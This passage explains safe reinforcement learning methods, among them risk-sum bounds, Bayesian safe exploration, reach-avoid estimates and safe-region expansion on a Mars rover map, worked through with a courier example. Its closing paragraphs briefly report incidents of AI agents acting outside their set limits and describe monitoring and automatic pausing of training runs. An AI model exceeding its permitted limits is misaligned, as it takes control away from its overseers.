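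The sum can also be too high. If two vans are both certain to hit the courier on the same move, the total is 200, even though the trip can end only once. This double counting can make the safer of two moves look more dangerous. Suppose two vans are waiting at the same traffic light, and there is a 60% chance that both will set off and hit the courier. Adding the two risks gives 120. Another move has a 90% chance of a collision with a single van, which gives 90, so the courier chooses the second move.

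A sum of risks is nevertheless a valid upper limit under certain conditions. For any one policy π,

$$P^{\pi}(\text{any collision}) \;\le\; \sum_k P_k^{\pi}$$

and this holds whether or not the hazards are related. Each term must be an undiscounted probability, every term must assume the same later behavior, and the sum must include every hazard. The limit is close to the truth when the risks are small. Two independent risks of 1% add up to 2%, and the true combined risk is 1.99%. Ten independent risks of 10% add up to 100%, but the true combined risk is 65%.

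Russell and Zimdars (2003) examined how to add separate estimates correctly in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In their design, several learners each have their own reward and their own Q-function, and a central arbitrator takes the action with the highest total. If the learners use ordinary Q-learning, each one assumes that it will get to choose the next action itself, and the agent as a whole can end up with a poor policy. The remedy is for every learner to use the action a′ that the arbitrator actually chooses:

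$$Q_j(s,a) \leftarrow Q_j(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_j + \gamma\,Q_j(s',a') - Q_j(s,a)\,\big]$$

This update is called *Sarsa*. Summing it over all the learners gives the same update for the total reward, so the total stays consistent with what the agent does. Russell and Zimdars showed that the agent can then reach the best overall policy.

In the example, if the courier always goes east from the cell between the vans, the risk is 0 for the first van and 90 for the second. If it goes east half the time and west half the time, the risk is 45 for each. The total is 90 in both cases, as it should be.

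Switching to Sarsa would not be enough to fix Torrey's agent, because each of her Q-functions takes only one van into account, while the courier's next move also depends on the other. The estimate for one van would therefore be an average over times when the other van was nearby and times when it wasn't. Giving every Q-function the positions of all the vans would solve this, but the courier could then no longer apply what it learned from one van to the others.

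Q-decomposition doesn't prevent double counting either, because it defines the total reward as the sum of the learners' rewards. When both vans hit the courier at once, that sum is −200 unless the designer assigns the failure to only one of them.

### Whether the courier will escape or merely could

Even with a single hazard, Torrey's estimates show only whether the courier can still escape. Suppose the courier enters a bus lane that it could leave safely on its next move. Instead, it continues straight 80% of the time because that is quicker, and a bus then hits it half the time. The estimate for entering the lane is 0, but an estimate based on the courier's actual policy would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 36.

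An estimate of 0 is appropriate if a safety filter will force the courier out of the lane, but not if nothing will intervene. Ahmed and Begum use the robot's own policy to find out whether that policy is about to fail. Their system corrects the robot when the estimate nears 0, so the estimate describes what the robot would do without the correction.

An estimate based on the current policy goes out of date whenever the policy changes. The estimate of 36 is too high if the courier learns to leave the bus lane, and it may be too low if Torrey's falling risk weight leads the courier to take more risks.

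Estimates based on the best next action also tend to be too low while the agent is still learning. Suppose all four moves out of a cell have a true risk of 50%, and each estimate is equally likely to be 20 points too high or too low, independently of the others. In 15 cases out of 16, at least one of them is 30%. The lowest estimate therefore averages 32.5%, and the cell looks much safer than it is, even though each estimate is right on average. The update then passes this error back to the moves that lead into the cell.

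### What the agent has not tried

A courier that has never entered an alley and one that has driven through it 1,000 times without an accident can both estimate the alley's risk as zero. In the first case, the zero is only the designer's starting value. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) uses a Bayesian estimate, which includes the agent's uncertainty as well as its best guess, so the agent can distinguish between the two cases.

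For every action in every state, the agent counts how often each possible next state has followed. The counts don't start at zero but at values that represent the agent's initial beliefs, as if it had already made some observations. If an outcome accounts for x of a total count of N, the agent's belief about its probability has

$$\text{mean} = \frac{x}{N}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{x\,(N-x)}{N^2\,(N+1)}$$

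From these beliefs, the agent calculates the risk of entering an unsafe state within the next few moves, assuming that it will choose the later actions it believes to be safest. It also approximates the variance of this risk, which depends on how uncertain each probability is and how strongly the risk depends on it. Then it adds a margin for its uncertainty:

$$\Phi = \text{mean} + \sqrt{\text{variance} \times \frac{C}{1-C}}$$

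According to Cantelli's inequality, the agent can be at least C confident that the true risk is no higher than Φ, provided that its beliefs are reasonable and the approximations are good. It normally considers only actions for which Φ is within a set limit. If no action meets the limit, it takes the one with the lowest mean risk.

Suppose the only danger is on the next move and C is 80%, which makes the margin two standard deviations. If collisions account for 1 of an action's 10 counts, the mean is 10% and Φ is about 28%. If they account for 100 of another action's 1,000 counts, the mean is still 10%, but Φ is about 12%. With a limit of 15%, the courier could take the second action but not the first.

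Mitta and colleagues tested the method on a 20×20 grid in which the agent had to cross a narrow, slippery bridge. The agent could see unsafe cells up to two steps away, and it slipped in a random wrong direction on 4% of its moves, or about 1% for each wrong outcome. The method limited the risk over the next two moves. The table gives averages over ten agents. Episodes that ran out of time count as neither successes nor failures.

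| Initial belief about each wrong outcome | Risk limit | Episodes | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| 1% (correct) | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| 6.25% | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| 20% (no information) | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| 20% (no information) | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | none | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

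With the same 1% limit, the agents with correct beliefs failed far more often than those that overestimated the danger. They walked right beside unsafe cells because they correctly estimated that the chance of slipping into one was small, while the other agents stayed one cell farther away. The limit covered only two moves at a time, so the agents with correct beliefs could take this small risk repeatedly, and they failed in almost 3% of episodes. A stricter limit nearly eliminated these failures without reducing the number of successes.

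Pessimism did not always help. When Mitta and colleagues also allowed diagonal moves, the pessimistic agents with the 1% limit failed 14.5 times, about as often as the agents with correct beliefs, and succeeded only 17.6 times in 500 episodes.

Agents that started with no information did badly under the strict limit for a different reason. Near a hazard, every action looked too risky, so they picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action then looked safest, and they kept repeating it. One agent spent much of its time standing still in one cell until it slipped out.

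A low estimate from this method can be misleading because the calculation counts only hazards that the agent has observed. The look-ahead is also short. In a version of *Pac-Man*, agents failed about 25% of games whether they looked two or three moves ahead, although Mitta and colleagues ran only one agent with each setting.

The confidence C that the agent requires also falls each time it visits a state, whether or not it has tried every action there. After enough visits, the margin almost disappears even for an untried action, and the agent relies on its initial guess. Mitta and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true risks if the agent keeps trying every action in every state it can reach, but the risk limit is meant to prevent this.

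### Estimated and true probabilities

In a small simulated environment, researchers can calculate the true probabilities and compare the estimates with them. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that must reach a goal without entering an unsafe state on the way. A simple way to estimate the agent's probability of success is to give the goal a value of 1, unsafe states a value of 0, and every other state the discounted average value of the next state.

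If the estimate is discounted, a success after T steps counts as only $\gamma^T$. With γ = 0.99, a courier that succeeds on 90% of its trips, always after 100 steps, gets an estimated chance of success of 0.9 × 0.366, or 33%. This underestimate makes the agent too cautious, whereas discounting a risk of failure makes it too bold.

To correct this, Pan and colleagues divide the estimate by the average value of $\gamma^T$ over successful attempts, which a separate network learns. For the courier, dividing by 0.366 brings the estimate back to 90%. But the corrected estimate can exceed the true probability, which the original never does if calculated exactly. If the network learned 0.30 instead of 0.366, the corrected estimate would be 110%.

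Pan and colleagues tested the correction in FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it. The corrected estimates were substantially closer to the true probabilities. They show this in a plot but don't give a number for the remaining error.

The test used the simple estimate described above, while their main algorithm uses another one that gives the agent more to learn from before it first reaches the goal:

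$$V(s) = \max\big\{h(s),\ \min\{g(s),\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\}\big\}$$

The functions g and h set the value to −M at the goal and +M in unsafe states, where M is a constant. The estimated probability of success is −V/M, with the same correction for delay, so failures subtract from the estimate instead of counting as zero. If a single move leads to the goal 90% of the time and to an unsafe state 10% of the time, the corrected estimate is 0.9 − 0.1 = 80%, not 90%. In this situation, an estimate of 50% would correspond to a true success rate of 75%.

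The results with simulated robots also suggest that these estimates are not good forecasts. Pan and colleagues set the required probability of success at 50%, but the robots reached the goal in 78% to 94% of attempts across four tasks. They attribute the higher success rates to the way their algorithm combines updates for cost and safety, though the subtraction of failures may contribute. With a one-legged hopping robot, any requirement from 10% to 70% led to a high success rate. A designer could have used the requirement to control the agent's caution, but not to predict how often the robot would succeed.

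Jang and colleagues instead ask how quickly the probability of survival falls over time, which requires neither a discount factor nor a fixed look-ahead. Suppose the courier is either on a quiet street or on a busy road. From the quiet street, it stays with probability 95% and moves to the busy road with probability 5%. From the busy road, it returns to the quiet street with probability 36%, stays with probability 54%, and has a collision with probability 10%.

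| Steps | Survival from the quiet street | Survival from the busy road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 73.8% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.0044% | 0.0035% |

Both probabilities approach zero, but they soon do so in a regular way. Each step multiplies them by about 0.99, and a courier that starts on the busy road has about 80% of the survival chance of one that starts on the quiet street. In general, the probability of surviving t steps from state s is approximately

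$$c\;\phi(s)\;\mu^{t}$$

for large t, where c is a constant. The number μ, here 0.99, measures the safety of the policy as a whole. The function φ compares the safety of different states, here 1 for the quiet street and 0.8 for the busy road. Mathematically, μ is an eigenvalue and φ is the matching eigenfunction. Jang and colleagues train a neural network so that the average score at the next step is μ times the score at the current one, and they learn μ along with it. Their version also scores individual actions.

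This score measures something narrower than a probability, so the courier's owner can't use a value of 0.8 to work out how likely the courier is to survive the next 50 steps. The approximation takes time to become accurate, and it normally requires that the agent can get from any safe state to any other. Like any estimate based on the current policy, the scores change when the policy does. Jang and colleagues warn that the scores may overestimate safety early in training, before the policy has settled.

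The scores were also tested on a real robot arm that had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan without spilling any. The scores came from recordings of 150 successful attempts and 203 failures. At each step, an imitation policy proposed 50 actions, the system ranked them by score, and the robot took the action at a chosen rank. In 20 trials at each rank, higher-scoring actions generally led to fewer accidents. In one failed attempt without this filter, the score dropped well before the almonds spilled.

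The exception was the highest-scoring action, and the robot did best when it took the one with the tenth-highest score. Jang and colleagues explain that always taking the top-scoring action makes the robot more likely to do something unlike anything in the recordings, and a high score for such an action is not good evidence that it is safe.

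## What can be learned when rewards and failures are rare

The agents described so far learn about danger from failures, either their own or someone else's. If failures are rare, there are few examples to learn from, and an agent that becomes safer produces even fewer. Rare rewards cause a separate problem, because an agent that never succeeds has nothing to aim for. Many real tasks have both problems.

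### What a clean record proves

Suppose the courier has made n trips without a collision. If its true chance of a collision on each trip is p, the probability of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. We can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) \approx -3$. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

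$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean trips, the owner can say that the collision rate is probably below 1%. The owner needs 30,000 clean trips, or 300 days at 100 trips a day, to say that it is probably below 1 in 10,000. One collision in those 30,000 trips raises the upper limit on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trips, or to roughly 1 in 6,300.

This calculation assumes that the trips are independent. If the danger depends on something that stays the same all day, such as roadworks, the owner has 300 independent trials rather than 30,000, and as many as 1% of days could be dangerous. Summer trips also provide no evidence about safety on ice.

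The 3/n rule also assumes that the courier follows the same policy on every trip, which a learning agent does not. A training record without failures comes from thousands of slightly different policies, and the latest may have made only one trip. To use the rule, the owner has to stop the learning before starting to count trips.

An agent has to experience failures itself to estimate a risk rather than just an upper limit on it. After k failures, the typical error in the estimated failure rate is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the rate. An error of 20% therefore requires 25 failures, which take about 250,000 trips to collect if the agent fails on 1 trip in 10,000. Replaying old accidents, as agents with intrinsic fear do, keeps the agent from forgetting them but adds no new failures from which to estimate the rate.

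### Meeting every danger at least once

An agent that learns only from its own failures must experience each kind of failure at least once. The number of kinds depends partly on how the designer describes the world. Torrey's courier counts as a different type for each number of packages from zero to four, so there are five kinds of collision, and the agent needs at least five collisions to list them all as anti-objectives. The first collision of each kind leaves the corresponding Q-function at zero, so the agent needs at least ten collisions before all five Q-functions reflect any danger. Even then, each Q-function may reflect the danger for only one relative position and direction of travel.

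With a single courier type, the agent could have completed the list after one collision. It needs the separate types to work out that it should collect packages before going to the platform, but they also lead to more collisions before the list is complete.

### How one harmless contact erases a danger

Torrey's agent can also lose what it has learned from a failure, because it forms a hypothesis only at the first contact and permanently deletes it after one counterexample. This rule works in her tasks because touching a van, a regular ghost or the skull always means failure.

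Suppose instead that brushing against a van causes failure only 10% of the time. The agent never forms the hypothesis if the first contact is harmless, and if the first contact does cause failure, the agent forms the hypothesis but deletes it after the next harmless contact. It therefore retains the hypothesis after n contacts only if all n caused failure, which has probability $p^n$ if each contact causes failure with probability p.

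| Chance that a contact causes failure | Danger still listed after 1 contact | After 10 contacts | After 100 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | almost never | almost never |
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As the agent gains experience, it therefore becomes less likely to know about any danger that doesn't cause failure every time. The trained Q-function for the deleted anti-objective stays in memory, but the agent uses only the Q-functions of anti-objectives in its current theory. It goes back to treating vans as harmless and fails in one of every ten contacts with them for as long as it runs.

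The rule could require a run of harmless contacts before the agent deletes an anti-objective. If the designer will tolerate a chance of harm below 1% per contact, the run could be about 300 contacts, in line with the 3/n limit. A danger that causes harm on 10% of contacts would almost never produce a run that long. The agent would also have to be able to form a hypothesis on a later contact, because the first might be harmless.

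Counting would not help with delayed harm, because the rule links causes only to effects that occur at the same moment. If the courier drives over broken glass and its tire fails 30 moves later, the agent does not see the glass and the failure together. It may instead blame an event that happens to occur for the first time when the tire fails, such as passing a mailbox. The agent drops that hypothesis the next time the courier passes a mailbox safely, and the glass never becomes an anti-objective.

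Making the puncture visible would not be enough either. If the designer treated a courier with a damaged tire as a new type of object, the agent could learn that glass produces this object, but it would not trace the danger back to the glass, just as it would not trace a dangerous dog back to the gate.

### When success is rare

An agent may take a very long time to succeed by chance. If the courier has four possible moves and must make ten particular ones in a row, random moves will produce that sequence about once in a million attempts.

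Dividing a task into objectives helps because the waiting times then add up instead of multiplying. Suppose a task has four stages, and an inexperienced agent completes each one by luck on 1% of tries. It would complete all four in a row once in 100 million tries. If it earns a reward for every stage and remembers what it has learned, it needs about 100 tries to complete each new stage for the first time, or about 400 in total.

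Needing less practice speeds up learning, and it can also greatly reduce the number of failures when an agent has to practise in the real world. If one attempt in ten ends in a collision, 400 attempts mean about 40 collisions, and 100 million attempts mean about 10 million.

Even with objectives, Torrey's agents learned the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* slowly, reaching a plateau after about 25 million actions. When she gave them *extended actions*, which last longer than the usual four frames, they reached the same plateau in about 2% of the time, or about half a million actions if she measured time in actions in both cases. Torrey does not count this improvement as an achievement of her method.

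The length of an action can matter so much because of dead ends. Once Joe has stepped off a high platform, nothing he does can save him, but FAILURE comes only when he lands. Suppose the fall lasts five steps and the agent can choose among eight actions at each step, none of which has any effect. The agent isn't given this information, so it learns a separate value for each action.

Since danger spreads back only from a step where every action looks bad, and each fall tests one action per step, the agent needs eight falls before the last step looks hopeless. It needs eight more for the step before that, and so on. The move that took Joe off the platform first looks dangerous after

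$$8 \times 5 + 1 = 41$$

falls at the earliest, not counting the one that revealed the danger. If a single action covers the whole fall, the agent learns the same thing from one more fall.

The drawback of long actions is that the agent can't change its decision partway through. This doesn't matter while Joe is falling, because he has no control then anyway, but a courier that commits to eight moves at a time can't stop for a van. Extended actions helped the agents learn faster, but their performance levelled off at the same point as before, with about one attempt in ten still ending in failure.

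Fatemi and colleagues' secure exploration addresses the same problem by capping dangerous actions to keep the agent out of dead ends while it looks for a reward. The agent can apply these caps only after it has learned where the dead ends are, and the 41 falls show how long that can take.

### When caution hides the reward

A cautious agent may never find out that a dangerous place contains something valuable. Suppose the agent would have to cross a narrow ledge to reach a reward it doesn't know about, and it estimates a small risk of falling. Torrey's agent explores only among the least risky actions, so it stays off the ledge as long as some other action looks safer.

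The falling risk weight doesn't help either. An agent that knows of no reward on the far side has an estimated reward of zero both for crossing and for staying where it is. Crossing then scores

$$0 - \beta \cdot \text{risk}$$

which is below zero for every positive β, however small. A lower risk weight makes an agent more willing to pay for a reward it already expects. It gives the agent no reason to look for one.

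Torrey's agent usually does have a reason to cross, because it learns about the key from the demonstration. If crossing brings it closer to the key, it will eventually cross as β falls. The demonstration therefore speeds up learning and also gives the agent its only reason to take a risk. If a reward lies beyond a danger and the demonstration gives no hint of it, the agent may never find that reward.

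Bad luck can have the same effect. Suppose each crossing has a 2% chance of a fall and a 0.5% chance of a large reward. The fall comes first in 80% of cases. If the agent gives up after one fall, it then misses the reward, even if the reward is large enough to justify the risk, and collects no further evidence that could reverse its decision. Tail criteria can also make an agent overlook a rare reward, as in one of Kang and Kwon's mazes.

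Seeking out unfamiliar states is no better than avoiding them. Many methods for rare rewards give the agent a bonus for reaching such states, which would lead it across the ledge but also into unfamiliar dangers. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem shows that an agent that explores without limit can end up destroyed or incapacitated.

More trials don't resolve the conflict in time. If one crossing in 100 leads to a reward, the agent can expect to find it after about 100 crossings. To show that the chance of a fall is below 1 in 10,000, it would have to cross 30,000 times without falling. The owner has to decide whether to allow the first crossing long before those results exist, so the decision has to rest on other evidence.

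### Extending a region known to be safe

An agent can learn about danger from the states it has already visited. A Mars rover can learn that steep ground is dangerous without sliding down a slope. It can measure the slope where it stands and, if slopes change gradually, infer that the next stretch is safe too. This method lets the agent learn from frequent measurements of how close it is to an accident instead of relying on rare accidents.

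In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) tested this idea on a simulated rover, using real terrain data from Mars.

Their algorithm is called CoLSafe-MDP. Each cell s of the map has an unknown safety value g(s), and the rover must stay in cells where g(s) is at least a threshold h. The rover starts in a set of cells already known to be safe. Murali and colleagues also assume a known limit L, the *Lipschitz constant*, on how much safety can change from one cell to the next. If the rover's readings show that g is at least l(s′) in a cell s′, then another cell s is safe whenever

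$$l(s') - L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert \ge h$$

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the two cells.

The rover repeats four steps:

1. It uses this rule to certify new cells.
2. It keeps only the cells that it can reach through safe cells and return from, so that it never enters a crater it can't leave.
3. It picks the cell on the edge of the safe region where its readings leave the most uncertainty.
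4. It drives there through certified cells and takes new readings.

When the uncertainty is low enough everywhere in the region, the rover stops exploring and looks for the best policy within it.

Because readings are noisy, the lower limit l(s′) is the estimated safety minus a margin. In the Mars test, safety was minus the tangent of the slope, and the steepest permitted slope was 29°, so h = −0.554. The table applies Murali and colleagues' formula, with their experimental settings, to a cell with an estimated slope of about 11° (a safety value of −0.2).

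| Readings in or next to the cell | Margin | Distance the cell can certify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0 cells |
| 10 | 0.15 | 2 cells |
| 100 | 0.10 | 3 cells |

The margin never falls below 0.08, because the estimate averages readings from neighboring cells, whose true safety may differ by that much. The rover can therefore almost never use a cell steeper than about 21° to certify its neighbor, even after thousands of readings. It may have to stop well before the ground becomes dangerous, and it can't reach any reward beyond that point unless there is another route.

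Under these assumptions, the probability that the rover never enters an unsafe cell is at least 1 − δ. Murali and colleagues set δ to 0.05, so the guarantee allows up to a 5% chance of at least one violation over the whole run. They also prove that the final policy comes close to the best one within the safe region, but with their settings the proof allows its return to fall short by more than 16. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100.

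The guarantee depends on L being large enough. Suppose the designer sets L to 0.08 but the true value is 0.2. The rover could then certify ground four cells away from a cell whose safety is certainly at least −0.2, even though that ground's true safety could be as low as −1, a slope of 45°. Murali and colleagues suggest that L is fairly intuitive to estimate from data, but the rover's first data come from the gentle terrain where it starts, which may contain no sudden changes. Setting L high enough for a cliff is safe, but then the rover can certify almost nothing.

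In the Mars test, a sixth of the cells on a 40×40 map were unsafe. CoLSafe-MDP entered none of them, while SNO-MDP, an older algorithm, entered one during exploration. A difference of one violation is too small to show which method is safer. CoLSafe-MDP ended with a higher average reward, 0.981 against 0.567. Murali and colleagues report that it certified nearly three times as many safe cells, but their count of 1,979 can't be right as stated, because the map has only 1,600 cells.

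The clearest improvement is in computing time. SNO-MDP uses *Gaussian processes*, a statistical method whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of readings, whereas the new method takes the same time for every update. It explored the map in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP. However, it expands the safe region more cautiously and so needs more moves, which may matter more than seconds of computing for a physical robot.

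CoLSafe-MDP assumes that the rover always moves as commanded. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption, since a rover may skid on sand. It requires a guaranteed way back to the starting region and a safe way to reach each new state, despite the randomness. The probabilities of skidding must be known in advance, the safety function must again be smooth, and the starting region must be one where the agent can always stay safe.

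Their method also lets another algorithm choose the destination and works out how to get there safely. This is useful when rewards are rare, because the agent can concentrate on certifying the safety of states that might lead to a goal. They tested the method in simulation and on a real robot arm that had to handle unfamiliar objects.

Both methods need a warning sign that changes gradually. Slope and the distance to a visible cliff edge are good ones for the rover. A courier that only records whether it has collided gets the same reading everywhere until its first collision. The chance that a driver runs a red light may not show up in any reading the courier can take, in which case careful expansion would not reveal it.

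### Harms that nobody can list in advance

The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a rough idea of how much danger remains undiscovered. It puts the chance that the next trial brings a new kind of failure at about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. Suppose the courier has had 40 failures of 12 kinds in 10,000 trips, and five of those kinds occurred only once. The chance of a new kind of failure on the next trip is then about 5 in 10,000, so about one failure in eight would be of a new kind. The estimate assumes that the next trip is like the previous ones.

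Developers of large AI models can't rely on that assumption when they train each new model by reinforcement learning. After incidents in which AI agents acted outside the limits set for them, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such frontier training run. OpenAI acknowledged that these safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A more capable model may do harm in ways that earlier models could not, so an earlier model's runs without incident don't count as trials of the new one, and a list of anti-objectives drawn from past incidents may be incomplete. The guidelines therefore also cover unpredicted harm and, as The Indian Express reported, recommend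 live monitoring and alerts that can automatically pause a run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company considered it responsible to train frontier models only if they had no live internet access, which limits the damage an unexpected action can do. Restricting access in this way doesn't require a list of harms, but a monitor still has to recognise a harmful action when one occurs.
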